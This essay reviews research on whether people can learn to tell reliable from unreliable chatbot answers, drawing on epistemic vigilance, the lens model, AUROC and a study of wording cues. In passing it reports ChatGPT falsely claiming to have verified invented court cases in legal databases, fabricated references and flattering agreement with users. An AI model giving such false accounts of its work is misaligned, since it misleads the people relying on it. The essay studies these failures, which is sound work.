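# Whether people can learn to tell when a conversational AI is reliable

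## The question, and four tests of whether a cue can be learned

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary prose, and some of the answers are wrong. Suppose a tenant asks one of these systems how much notice her landlord must give before entering the flat, and then how long she has to contest a deduction from her deposit. Both replies arrive within seconds, and each is four polite sentences long with no sign of hesitation. The first is correct, but the second gives a deadline that does not exist where she lives. She asked because she did not know the law, so she has little to check the replies against, and they are equally fluent.

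A human adviser would probably have given her more to judge by. People notice when a speaker hesitates or hedges, and they remember who has been wrong before. Each of these is a cue, something a person can observe that might indicate whether an answer is right. Conversational systems also give cues, including the wording and length of an answer, the sources it lists, sometimes a confidence score, and the record of earlier answers, but these may not mean what they would in a person.

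In January 2026, Maynard asked in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* whether people could learn what an AI's cues actually mean. Either the cues are learnable, meaning they contain patterns people can detect and adjust to, or AI is a fundamentally different kind of challenge.

People may learn to be sceptical of AI as it becomes familiar. Maynard notes that they learned to be sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and that suspicion of salespeople and political rhetoric has the same cultural origin. But AI replies may contain nothing for people to learn from, because features such as fluency are real properties of the system that lack the information they would carry in a person. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals". He does not choose between the two possibilities. He suggests that clear, repeated feedback about errors could teach people an appropriate scepticism,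 but concedes that many errors may go unnoticed. He also proposes, as future research, a search for cues in AI output that predict accuracy and that users can learn to detect.

### The habits people start from

The psychology behind the question comes largely from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010). The paper argues that humans have mental mechanisms, which it calls epistemic vigilance, for checking communicated information and its source. Listeners gain a great deal from what others tell them, but speakers have their own interests, and anyone who believed everything would be easy to exploit. Since people keep communicating, they must place their trust well enough to benefit on average. A speaker worth believing has to be competent, which means having the information, and benevolent, which means being willing to share it truthfully.

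A rival view holds that people believe a statement first and doubt it only afterwards. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. Participants tended to remember false statements as true when the experimenters distracted them during the signal, as one would expect if people accept statements by default. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with statements that would matter to a reader if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic acceptance.

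Sperber and colleagues prefer an account in which understanding and checking start together, and people accept what they are told unless the check turns up a reason to doubt it. They compare this to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, and can do so safely because each of them watches, mostly unconsciously, where the others are heading.

Some of this equipment probably evolved alongside human communication, and people learn some of it. The learning starts early. Two-year-olds often contradict statements they believe to be false, three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before, and by age four, children can predict that an incompetent informant will be less reliable. Adults acquire more specific suspicions from their culture. The learned part matters most for Maynard's question, because a purely evolved response to fluent speech could stay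 mismatched to AI for as long as evolution takes to change it.

Detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour is hard, however, even for people with training and even when the liar is three years old, according to the research that Sperber and colleagues review. The children who preferred accurate informants used track record rather than demeanour, and track record helps only people who find out afterwards who was right.

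### The right amount of trust, and trust in the right answers

In everyday talk about trusting AI, people conflate calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated or felt confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of trust.

Two hypothetical systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first prints "70% confident" beside every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from the number which 30 answers are wrong. The second prints 99% beside each right answer and 95% beside each wrong one. Its average stated confidence is about 98%, which is about 28 points too high, so it is badly calibrated. But a user who noticed the pattern could separate the right answers from the wrong ones without a mistake.

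Users differ in the same two ways. Suppose a user relies on all 100 answers, meaning that she acts on them or adopts them, whatever she says about trust. After reading that chatbots make mistakes, she relies on only 50, chosen at random. On average, she now relies on 15 fewer wrong answers and 35 fewer correct ones. She has become more suspicious but no better at telling which answers are wrong.

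This makes the advertising precedent look weaker. The public learned, at least in large part, to discount advertisements as a class. People could probably learn to discount AI answers in the same way, but that would not tell the tenant which of her two answers to doubt.

A common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right answers a person accepts against the share of wrong answers she accepts, as her threshold for accepting moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.0. Suppose three right answers have confidence scores of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong answers have scores of 70 and 50. The right answer has the higher score in five of the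 six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

If somebody told the tenant that exactly one of her two answers was wrong, and she chose the one that scored higher on some cue, her chance of choosing correctly would be that cue's AUROC. *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) gives the same equivalence for observers who pick which of two medical scans contains a signal.

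The AUROC depends only on how the answers rank. A plain correlation between confidence and accuracy would be more familiar, but Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that response biases distort it. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* points out that people can choose to use the low or high end of a confidence scale, and a measure of ability should not change when they do.

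An AUROC can sound better than it is, so it helps to translate it into a share of correct decisions. Assume that a cue's values for right answers and for wrong answers follow two normal distributions (bell curves) of equal spread, and write d′ for the distance between their means, counted in standard deviations. Draw one answer from each. The difference between the two values is itself normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the right answer comes out ahead with probability

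AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) sets out the proof.

More often a user sees one answer at a time and has to accept or reject it. If half the answers are right, she does best by putting her threshold midway between the two means, at a distance of d′/2 from each, which gives

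best accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) gives the same result as an error rate, which is Φ(−d′/2) at that threshold. A few values show how the two scales compare.

| AUROC | d′ | Best accuracy at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 57% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 72% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 82% |

A weak cue looks more useful when half of a system's answers are right than when most are. If 90% are right, a user who accepts every answer already makes the correct decision 90% of the time. A cue with an AUROC of 0.70 improves on that by about a hundredth of a percentage point, because the best threshold rejects almost no answers. Such a cue may still be useful where an error is far worse than an extra check, because it indicates which answers to check first.

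### The lens model

A cue may predict the truth well even if the people who see it don't use it. Psychologists have long used the lens model to separate these two facts. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit Fritz Heider with the original idea and Egon Brunswik with turning it into a tool for experiments. In the model, a person wants to know something she cannot observe, such as tomorrow's temperature, and judges it through cues she can observe, such as today's temperature and rainfall. These cues are the lens. On one side of it is how strongly each cue is actually associated with the truth, called its cue validity. On the other is how much weight the person gives each cue in her judgment. Her achievement is the correlation between her judgments and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

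In an early application of the method in 1955, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots, then compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median achievement was 0.47. Because Hammond had the cues, the judgments and the test scores, he could also work out which features correlated with IQ and which ones the clinicians used.

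The lens model equation breaks achievement into parts. An analyst fits one linear model that predicts the truth from the cues and a second that predicts the person's judgments from the same cues. Then

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

Re measures how well the cues predict the truth, which is the fit of the first model. Rs measures how consistent the judge is, which is the fit of the second model to her judgments. G measures how closely the weights she gives the cues match the right weights, and the analyst computes it as the correlation between the two models' predictions. C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It picks up cues that the analyst omitted and cues that people use non-linearly. When C is near zero, achievement is roughly the product of G, Re and Rs.

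Suppose one judge has an Re of 0.6 and an Rs of 0.8 but weighs the cues badly, with a G of 0.2. Her achievement is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.10. If training raises her G to 0.9, her achievement rises to 0.43. A second judge is equally consistent and already weighs the cues well, with a G of 0.8, but his cues are much poorer, with an Re of 0.15. His achievement is also about 0.10, and even a perfect G of 1.0 would raise it only to 0.12. An experimenter who recorded only how often the two judges were right would find them equally bad at the task, and would miss that learning to weigh the cues better would help the first judge far more than the second.

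If half the answers are right and the bell curves are the same as before, an Re of 0.6 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86, and the best possible user would decide correctly 77% of the time. An Re of 0.15 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, and the best possible user would decide correctly 56% of the time.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of lens model studies, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. Mean achievement was 0.55, with averages of 0.81 for G, 0.80 for Rs and 0.79 for Re. G did not correlate with Re, meaning that people matched the right weights about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. This mildly supports the hopeful answer to Maynard's question, because it suggests that where people do badly, the reason may be poor cues. But in most of these tasks, participants were given a list of cues. Where they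 had to find or infer the cues themselves, C averaged 0.13 instead of 0.03, presumably because they used information that the investigators had left out of their models. Chatbot users also have to find their own cues, so a study that codes only length and hedging could miss other cues they notice.

### When experience teaches

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes when people learn to weigh cues well through practice. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition and Gary Klein had spent his studying experts whose intuitions work, but they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something from memory. It can therefore develop only if the environment is regular enough to supply valid cues and the person has an adequate chance to learn them.

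Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could detect dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers went through past cases with them and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Applying the adult rules to newborns would have meant misreading those cues, but the nurses had learned what they meant in newborns. Users would need to learn in a similar way to judge an AI by different rules from those they apply to people.

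Stock trading fails the regularity condition. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information predicted how a particular stock would do, the price would already reflect it, so a trader's years of experience give little reason to trust his hunches. Some environments are worse because experience in them teaches the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls these environments wicked. In one example, an early twentieth-century physician often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions regularly came true. A user who tests a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot whether it is sure may be getting confirmation that is not much more reliable.

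Feeling that you have learned a cue doesn't show that you have. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments barely predicted performance, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. Users' claims that they can tell when a chatbot is making things up are therefore poor evidence that they can.

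Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback, or learning whether each judgment was right, helped people improve. People did improve with practice, and achievement rose by 0.18 on average over the course of the learning studies. But the kind of feedback that went with larger gains in the judge's own part of performance (G × Rs) was task information, which is information about how the cues actually relate to the truth. This comparison is across studies that differed in many other ways, and earlier research had found outcome feedback useful in simple tasks with about two cues. A hundred or so laboratory trials is also much less practice than a nurse gets. Still, the nursing researchers also ended up providing task information, by turning their list of cues into a course for new nurses. Users of AI might likewise do better if someone told them which cues to watch than if they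 were left to find out from their mistakes.

### Four tests

To be learnable, a cue must pass four tests. It must be valid, and people must be able to notice it, learn from feedback how much weight to give it, and apply it to new cases. Neither Maynard nor the judgment researchers present these as a series of tests. The four tests combine the terms of the lens model with Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, and add a requirement that matters more for AI than for judging infants or fires.

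1. *Signal.* Does what the user sees carry information about correctness? An analyst can answer this without any human participants, by marking a large set of answers right or wrong and computing the AUROC, or Re, of the visible cues. Hidden cues do not count. A model's internal probabilities may separate right answers from wrong ones, but they do nothing for the tenant until somebody displays them. If every visible cue fails here, Maynard's "different kind of challenge" is the correct description, and no amount of practice on the user's side will help.

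2. *Use.* Do people weigh the cue properly? This is the territory of G and Rs. A user can go wrong by ignoring a valid cue or by leaning on an empty one, and she can also apply a sensible rule erratically. The evidence has to come from what people rely on, because someone may profess distrust of a source and follow its advice anyway. Failure at this point is an ordinary shortcoming that instruction might repair.

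3. *Learning.* Do people improve with the feedback they really get? Feedback here means finding out, after judging an answer, whether it was in fact right. An experimenter can supply it after every trial. The tenant finds out about her deadline weeks later, if at all, and by then may not remember where she got it. The improvement also has to be in discrimination, since a participant who has merely grown warier of everything will catch more errors and reject more good answers along with them.

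4. *Stability.* Does the skill survive a new topic, a new model or another round of training? Kahneman and Klein think that expertise is usually patchy even in good professionals: weather forecasters, for instance, do better with routine temperature and rain than with hail. A cue that works for questions of law could be empty for arithmetic. The larger worry is that the source itself changes. A newborn's signs of infection stay the same after nurses have learned to read them, whereas a developer can alter how a model words its answers with the next release, and may do so precisely because users had begun to react to the wording.

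## The argument that conversational AI is a new kind of source

Maynard suspects that AI is a different kind of challenge because conversational systems can produce, with almost no effort, the features that make a human speaker seem trustworthy. In people, these features are informative because they usually take some effort to produce. Maynard presents this as a hypothesis, not a finding. His argument has roughly five premises, though he does not number them.

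1. Fluency, warmth and responsiveness carry information when they come from a person, because they cost that person something. Explaining a complicated matter smoothly usually takes organised knowledge, and attending to somebody's particular situation takes time that could go elsewhere.
2. A language model produces all of these at almost no cost, whether or not the content of its answer is right.
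3. The answer looks as if it had taken the effort a person would have needed, so readers do not see how cheap it was.
4. The system has no visible stake in whether anyone believes it.
5. People accept what they are told unless something gives them a reason to doubt it.

If all five hold, people will tend to accept wrong answers from a conversational system without the suspicion that protects them from unreliable people, even when nobody has lied to them or meant any harm. Maynard compares this to infection by a new pathogen, which a healthy immune system may ignore because nothing on the pathogen's surface matches a threat it can recognise.

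Experiments support the idea that people take ease of processing as a sign of truth, a habit psychologists call the fluency heuristic. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments in which people judged statements to be truer in an easy-to-read font than in a harder one, and rated aphorisms as more accurate if they rhymed. Maynard adds work by Fazio and colleagues in which fluency swayed people even when they knew better. These experiments show that people rely on fluency, but not that it was ever a good guide to truth. A liar can use a clear font as easily as anyone else, so the habit could mislead people long before chatbots existed.

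Maynard also cites a 2017 study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg, *Unveiling the truth: Warnings reduce the repetition-based truth effect*, as evidence that the effect persists despite explicit warnings. Judging by its title, warnings reduce the effect somewhat, even if they do not eliminate it.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that models sound the same whether they are right or wrong. Maynard argues that a person hesitates because she feels unsure, whereas a language model predicts likely next words and has no such feeling. When a voice assistant pauses or says "um", he adds, its designers put that in to make it sound natural. This does not quite establish the premise. A thermometer feels nothing either, but its reading still varies with the temperature. A model that feels no doubt could likewise word its right and wrong answers differently, and the way to find out is to compare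 them.

### Why people do not discount AI answers like sales talk

People already discount claims that anyone can make. Buyers, for example, give little weight to a seller's claim that a product is the best on the market. Signalling theorists call such claims "cheap signals", and people might be able to discount a chatbot's fluency in the same way.

Maynard thinks that people will find it harder to learn when to doubt a chatbot than to learn to doubt slogans and sales talk. Everyone can see that a slogan takes little effort to write, but a clear, well-organised explanation of tenancy law looks like the work of someone who knows tenancy law. Sales talk also comes with an obvious motive, such as earning a commission or winning an election, which puts people on guard. Advertisements address everybody at once, whereas a chatbot answers the user's own question, which in a person would be a sign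 of having paid attention.

Maynard calls a conversational AI's non-signals "honest" because the system really is fluent and responsive, so a wary user has no pretence to see through.

Warmth works similarly. A person's concern is informative partly because it takes up her attention and leaves her open to disappointment. A model can be warm to everyone without either. Another mark of competence in people is knowing its limits, and Maynard thinks models lack this. A doctor who refers a patient to a cardiologist because the problem is outside her specialty gives the patient a reason to trust what she says within it.

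People may even be drawn to AI because it appears to have no self-interest. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that people who see human advisers as biased or unreliable rely instead on AI, which they see as more neutral or competent. Maynard himself notes that the companies behind the systems may have interests even if the systems do not.

### Five ordinary ways of judging a source

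The philosopher P. D. Magnus reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *On trusting chatbots* (2025). He takes five strategies that people use to decide whether to believe what they read online, and argues that each works badly on a chatbot.

One strategy is to rely on authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have authority because it models discourse but not the world the discourse is about. He imagines training a language model on records of chess games and everything people say about chess. It might play well for a while and then make an illegal move, or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of a move. He considers a counterexample in which researchers trained a model on games of Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. He replies that this model was trained only on games, whereas a chatbot's advice on Othello could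 also reflect what people have written about Shakespeare's play.

His practical example comes from 2023, when a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

A source may not need to care about truth, or have a model of the world, to deserve belief. Magnus himself believes a retailer's website when it lists a product as out of stock. A chatbot could earn the same kind of trust if somebody measured how often it was right. His better objection is that no such figure would stay meaningful for long. It would depend on the chatbot, the topic and the exact wording of the question, and developers may change the system between conversations. This concern is the reason for the stability test.

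Readers also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to learn a subject while learning to talk about it. Magnus argues that chatbots break this correlation because they are trained to produce text that looks like what experts write. Maynard makes a similar argument about fluency.

A third strategy is to ask whether the claim is plausible, and Magnus grants that this can help people reject false answers. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label from a handful of philosophy papers, and it told him that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows no philosophy can reject that answer because two of the names don't match. But Magnus argues that plausibility is a poor reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot does not show whether it is asserting something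 or guessing. The tenant would not catch a made-up deadline of a reasonable length by checking whether it was plausible.

People can also test a source on what they already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, but spot-checking is a better name here because calibration has another meaning. It works with a human expert because her knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. ChatGPT, by contrast, could answer well about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in philosophy of science, but terribly about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. A user who spot-checked it on the first topic would have trusted it on the second.

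The last strategy is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus says that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and that a reader who will consult traditional sources anyway hardly needs the chatbot. He supports the point about repeated questions with the lawyer's case, but the lawyer asked ChatGPT to confirm its own answer, which is different from asking the original question again from scratch to see whether it gives the same cases.

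Magnus concedes that his list may be incomplete and that the strategies can work in combination, so he does not claim to have proved that nobody can trust a chatbot. His examples also come from ChatGPT 3.5. Many current systems search the web and list sources that users can check, which the lawyers did not have.

### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

Persuasion fails more often than we would expect if people were so easily led by surface features. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, collected evidence that most attempts at mass persuasion, including propaganda, advertising and missionary campaigns, achieve little. People tend to resist new claims, especially those that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. On this view, AI would be one more source that people are well equipped to resist.

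Maynard accepts that human defences generally work and asks whether AI is an exception. His main evidence is a study by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models. By his account, messages written by AI changed attitudes more than messages written by people. He admits that the study measured short-term changes in attitude and does not test his hypothesis directly.

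*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) gives a fuller reply. Marcus Kubsch, who studies science education, agrees with Mercier about human communication but thinks people's defences work there because the cues have anchors. Listeners can weigh a speaker's interests, and she damages her reputation if she is repeatedly confident and wrong. Developers train language models to give answers that readers prefer, so the models sound confident without the accountability that makes a person's confidence informative. As Kubsch puts it, "Optimization severs the cues from those anchors." How strongly training on human approval has this effect is an empirical question, but the argument depends only on there being some effect.

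Kubsch adds that users can learn very little about where a chatbot's claim came from. When a person makes a claim, they can ask who first made it and how that person knew. A chatbot that gives no citations leaves them no source to ask about, and when it does give citations, invented references look the same as genuine ones. He cites a check of research proposals drafted by a leading model without access to the literature, which found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated.

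This loss is not entirely new. Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik (2025), in *Talking and Thinking with AI*, point out that much of the web was already anonymous, with no face or tone of voice to go by and often no reputation. But web users at least had to choose among several sources, whereas a chatbot usually gives them one finished answer. Chatbot users do have something to go by, since developers have commercial reputations to lose. However, a developer's reputation depends on how its system performs over millions of answers, and the tenant needs to know whether one particular answer is reliable.

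Kubsch concludes that users have to judge the content itself. He gives the example of a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. A correct answer is that some of the energy of motion turns into heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor. A wrong answer that is easy to reject, if the student knows that energy is conserved, is that each bounce uses up energy. A third answer is that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises and so dissipates a little of its kinetic energy. This is also wrong, because gravity adds back as much kinetic energy on the way down as it removes on the way up. But the student has to work that out, and the technical language may make her think she doesn't need to.

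The reply to Mercier therefore succeeds only in part. Some of the resistance he describes comes from comparing a claim with what one already believes, and people can still do that when the claim comes from an AI. But the comparison protects them only where they have relevant beliefs. The tenant lacked this protection because she had no beliefs about her deadline, which was her reason for asking.

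### Misleading old cues and learnable new ones

If Maynard and Magnus are right about fluency, style and warmth, they have shown that habits formed on people give bad results on chatbots. People may still be able to form new habits, as the nurses in neonatal intensive care did. Even Maynard's comparison with the immune system allows for this, because immune systems commonly learn to recognise a pathogen after meeting it.

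A second gap in the argument is that it doesn't specify what kind of mistake fluency causes. If all of a system's answers are equally fluent, fluency can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can't make her worse at it either. It raises her trust in all of them, which harms her calibration but not her discrimination. If some answers are more fluent than others for reasons unrelated to correctness, relying on fluency does harm discrimination, and learning to ignore it would repair the damage. In terms of the lens model, fluency would then be a cue with almost no validity to which people give considerable weight. Neither possibility has any bearing on the validity of the other cues.

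Magnus's own example suggests two habits that might help users tell when ChatGPT is unreliable. ChatGPT did badly on a topic that only a handful of papers discuss and could do well on a much-discussed one, so users might learn to treat a topic's obscurity as a warning. They might also learn to repeat important questions in a fresh conversation. When Magnus asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT answered that it had no information. It produced its confident paragraphs only after he had led up to the thesis through inductive risk. A user who asked both ways would have seen the two answers conflict. This is one example from one old model, and both habits may fail with its successors. But it shows that a source can still give users something to learn from when all five familiar strategies fail.

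Maynard could reply that some reactions to fluency may be too automatic to correct consciously. Kubsch is more hopeful. He distinguishes a quick reflex that treats confidence and fluency as signs of competence from a learned standard of what trustworthy science looks like, and he thinks the learned standard can override the reflex. Someone with a sophisticated standard may see appropriate hedging as a sign of a careful source and find uniform confidence suspicious. But he notes that people keep preferring the confident source until something, such as an error, shows that its confidence was unwarranted. And if a chatbot always sounds equally confident, suspicion of confidence lowers trust in all its answers equally.

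### What the precedent of advertising can teach

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and then draw on that knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. A shopper who recognises a "limited-time offer" as a tactic can discount the urgency and may also think less of the seller. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) reviews the results of consumer researchers' work with the idea since then.

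Maynard doubts that people would use persuasion knowledge with AI, because they use it once they recognise that somebody is trying to persuade them, and a chatbot seems to be helping. But people can probably overcome this obstacle by learning that a helpful tone doesn't guarantee accuracy. Many seem to have learned this already. Jaidka and Cai cite a study of more than 81,000 people in 159 countries in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. In another survey, of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, two thirds said they used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. So general suspicion is already widespread, and people who express it still rely on AI.

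A more serious problem with the parallel is motive. A shopper who knows that the seller wants her money can doubt the claims that would make her buy. An invented legal deadline serves nobody's purpose, so thinking about motives would not help the tenant spot it. The exception is flattery. If a system tends to agree with its users, its errors lean in a predictable direction, and a user who knew this could give less weight to answers that matched the beliefs she had already shared with it.

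### How well people read one another

The argument that AI is a new kind of source also depends on a comparison that overstates how easy people are to read. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell strangers' lies from truths after a brief encounter, without training or special equipment. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.56.

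People might fail to detect lies because they watch for the wrong things or because liars give little away. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used the lens model to decide between these explanations, and found that people fail because the behaviour of liars and truth-tellers hardly differs. The weights people gave to behaviour matched the right ones very well. In surveys, people in most countries say that liars avoid eye contact, which is not a valid cue, but eye contact had little relation to people's actual judgments (a correlation of −0.15). Judgments followed impressions of incompetence (0.59) and ambivalence (0.49) much more closely. People also treated detailed accounts as more truthful, which is correct, though the real relation is weak.

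Hidden information is not unique to AI, since a human speaker may also know that a statement is false without showing it. People also judge human speakers by features, such as a baby face, that don't indicate whether they are lying. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, people tend to find baby-faced speakers credible, and a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that people believed credible-looking liars more often than truth-tellers who did not look credible.

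Hartwig and Bond conclude that lie detection is better improved by making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, for instance by changing how they are questioned, than by teaching people which cues to watch. If right and wrong AI answers turn out to look as similar as liars and truth-tellers do, the same advice would apply to chatbots, and making the answers easier to tell apart would be a job more for developers than for users.

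People get by despite this because they seldom have to judge a stranger by demeanour alone. They know the speaker's record or can ask someone who does, and they check what matters. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the participants already knew each other, so their 54% figure is for people who lacked most of these resources.

Lie detection is an imperfect comparison, though, because liars try to hide what they know, while the tenant's human adviser would usually be trying to help. An honest adviser who was unsure of the deadline might well say so, whereas a chatbot may give the wrong deadline without any sign of doubt. The relevant human baseline is therefore how well people notice honest mistakes, which may be easier than detecting lies.

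### When Maynard expects people to cope, and who he thinks may not

Besides error feedback, Maynard lists other circumstances in which he expects his argument to apply less. A warning that a system may be unreliable should make people more vigilant, and so should knowing that a decision has serious consequences. Experts may catch errors in their own field, and people who compare an AI's answer with other sources may stay on guard.

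None of these necessarily makes people better at reading an AI's cues. A warning may only lower trust in all of an AI's answers. Experts and users who compare sources catch errors by checking an answer's content against something else, so they don't need a reliable cue in the answer. Anyone with another source can do this, but few seem to. Jaidka and Cai report a study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked on a source cited in an AI-generated search summary in only 1% of visits. Of the things Maynard names, only error feedback could teach people what the cues mean.

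He also suggests, in what he calls speculation, that sophisticated users may be more exposed than others. They use AI more, so whatever effects it has may accumulate. They may also look less carefully because they are confident they would notice if something were wrong. An expert programmer might catch every invented function name but miss how the system has influenced her choice of approach. People who work with AI all day may come to treat its output as part of their own thinking and stop evaluating it. Clever people are also good at defending conclusions they have already reached. In research by Kahan and colleagues, participants who were better with numbers were more politically polarised because they used their skill selectively.

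Nobody has tested this directly on AI, and Maynard grants that experience could equally make heavy users better judges. Kubsch expects the opposite pattern in schools. He thinks giving every pupil the same AI would widen the gap between the better and the less well prepared, because evaluating an answer takes knowledge and a disposition to use it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that the participants who most enjoy effortful thinking were best able to resist a persuasive model, which is some evidence against one version of the speculation. But enjoying hard thinking is not the same as using AI all day or being an expert, so it remains possible that the programmer misses the system's influence on her approach.

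## How much wording and model confidence reveal about correctness

The signal test checks Maynard's claim that a model's answers read the same whether they are correct or not. Researchers take answers already marked right or wrong and measure features of the wording, such as an answer's length or how often it contains "maybe". They use some of the answers to fit a classifier that estimates from these features the probability that an answer is right, then compute its AUROC on the rest.

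The split between training and test data has to keep all answers to the same question on the same side. Otherwise the classifier can recognise a question and predict its usual outcome. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that this kind of leak inflated results in Kirin's earlier work.

The AUROC estimates how well a reader could do with those features if she knew exactly how to weigh them. She could do better by noticing things in the text that nobody counted, such as a false statement.

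### Nine features of wording

Xiong, Liu and colleagues ran this test in *CoRA* (2026) on three small open-weight models: Ministral 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three sets, covering math word problems (MathQA), medical licensing exams (MedQA) and elementary science (OpenBookQA). The models wrote a short explanation in numbered steps before choosing each answer.

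The classifier used nine kinds of feature from the explanation. Three measure its length, number of steps and average sentence length. Another three count hedges such as "likely", connectives such as "therefore", and signs of backtracking such as "wait" or "actually". The last three measure the share of digits, the rate of repeated three-word sequences and the variety of vocabulary.

On the medical and science questions, these features barely predicted whether an answer was correct. Xiong and colleagues tested each model untrained and after three kinds of training, and the AUROCs on these two sets ranged from 0.48 to 0.63 and averaged 0.55. Under the bell-curve assumptions from the first section, with an AUROC of 0.55 and half the answers right, a user who weighs the features as well as the classifier does and sets the best threshold would decide correctly 54% of the time.

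Wording was more informative in mathematics.

| AUROC on MathQA | Untrained | Trained on correctness only | CoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.665 | 0.592 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.694 | 0.670 | 0.695 |

Maynard's premise is wrong about mathematics, at least for these models, and close to right about medicine and elementary science. Xiong and colleagues suggest that correctness in medicine and science depends more on knowledge that doesn't show in surface wording. A model going wrong in a calculation may write more steps or recheck them, but a sentence naming the wrong drug can read just like one naming the right drug.

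The third column is for the training method that gives the paper its name, short for confidence-rationale alignment. The model produces eight answers to each training question, and the training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 max(C − Q, 0)

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen option. Q is a score between 0 and 1 from a second model, which judges how well the explanation supports the chosen option without seeing the correct one. T is high when C and Q are both high and close together. A correct answer with a C of 0.9 earns 1.18 if Q is also 0.9, but 1.01 if Q is only 0.4. A wrong answer with a C of 0.9 and a Q of 0.4 earns −0.23, and it would earn −0.08 if C were 0.4.

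The nine features became more informative in Qwen2.5, although nothing in this reward refers to them. Xiong and colleagues highlight the rise from 0.592 to 0.741, which would take the best possible user from 57% to 68% correct decisions at even odds. But the lower figure comes from the model trained only on correctness. The untrained model scored 0.665, equivalent to 62% correct decisions, so about half of the rise recovers what correctness-only training seems to have removed. With 500 answers per figure, sampling error alone is about 0.05 either way. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore probably real, but CoRA's gain over the untrained model is less certain. The other two models gained 0.026 and 0.001 over their untrained versions.

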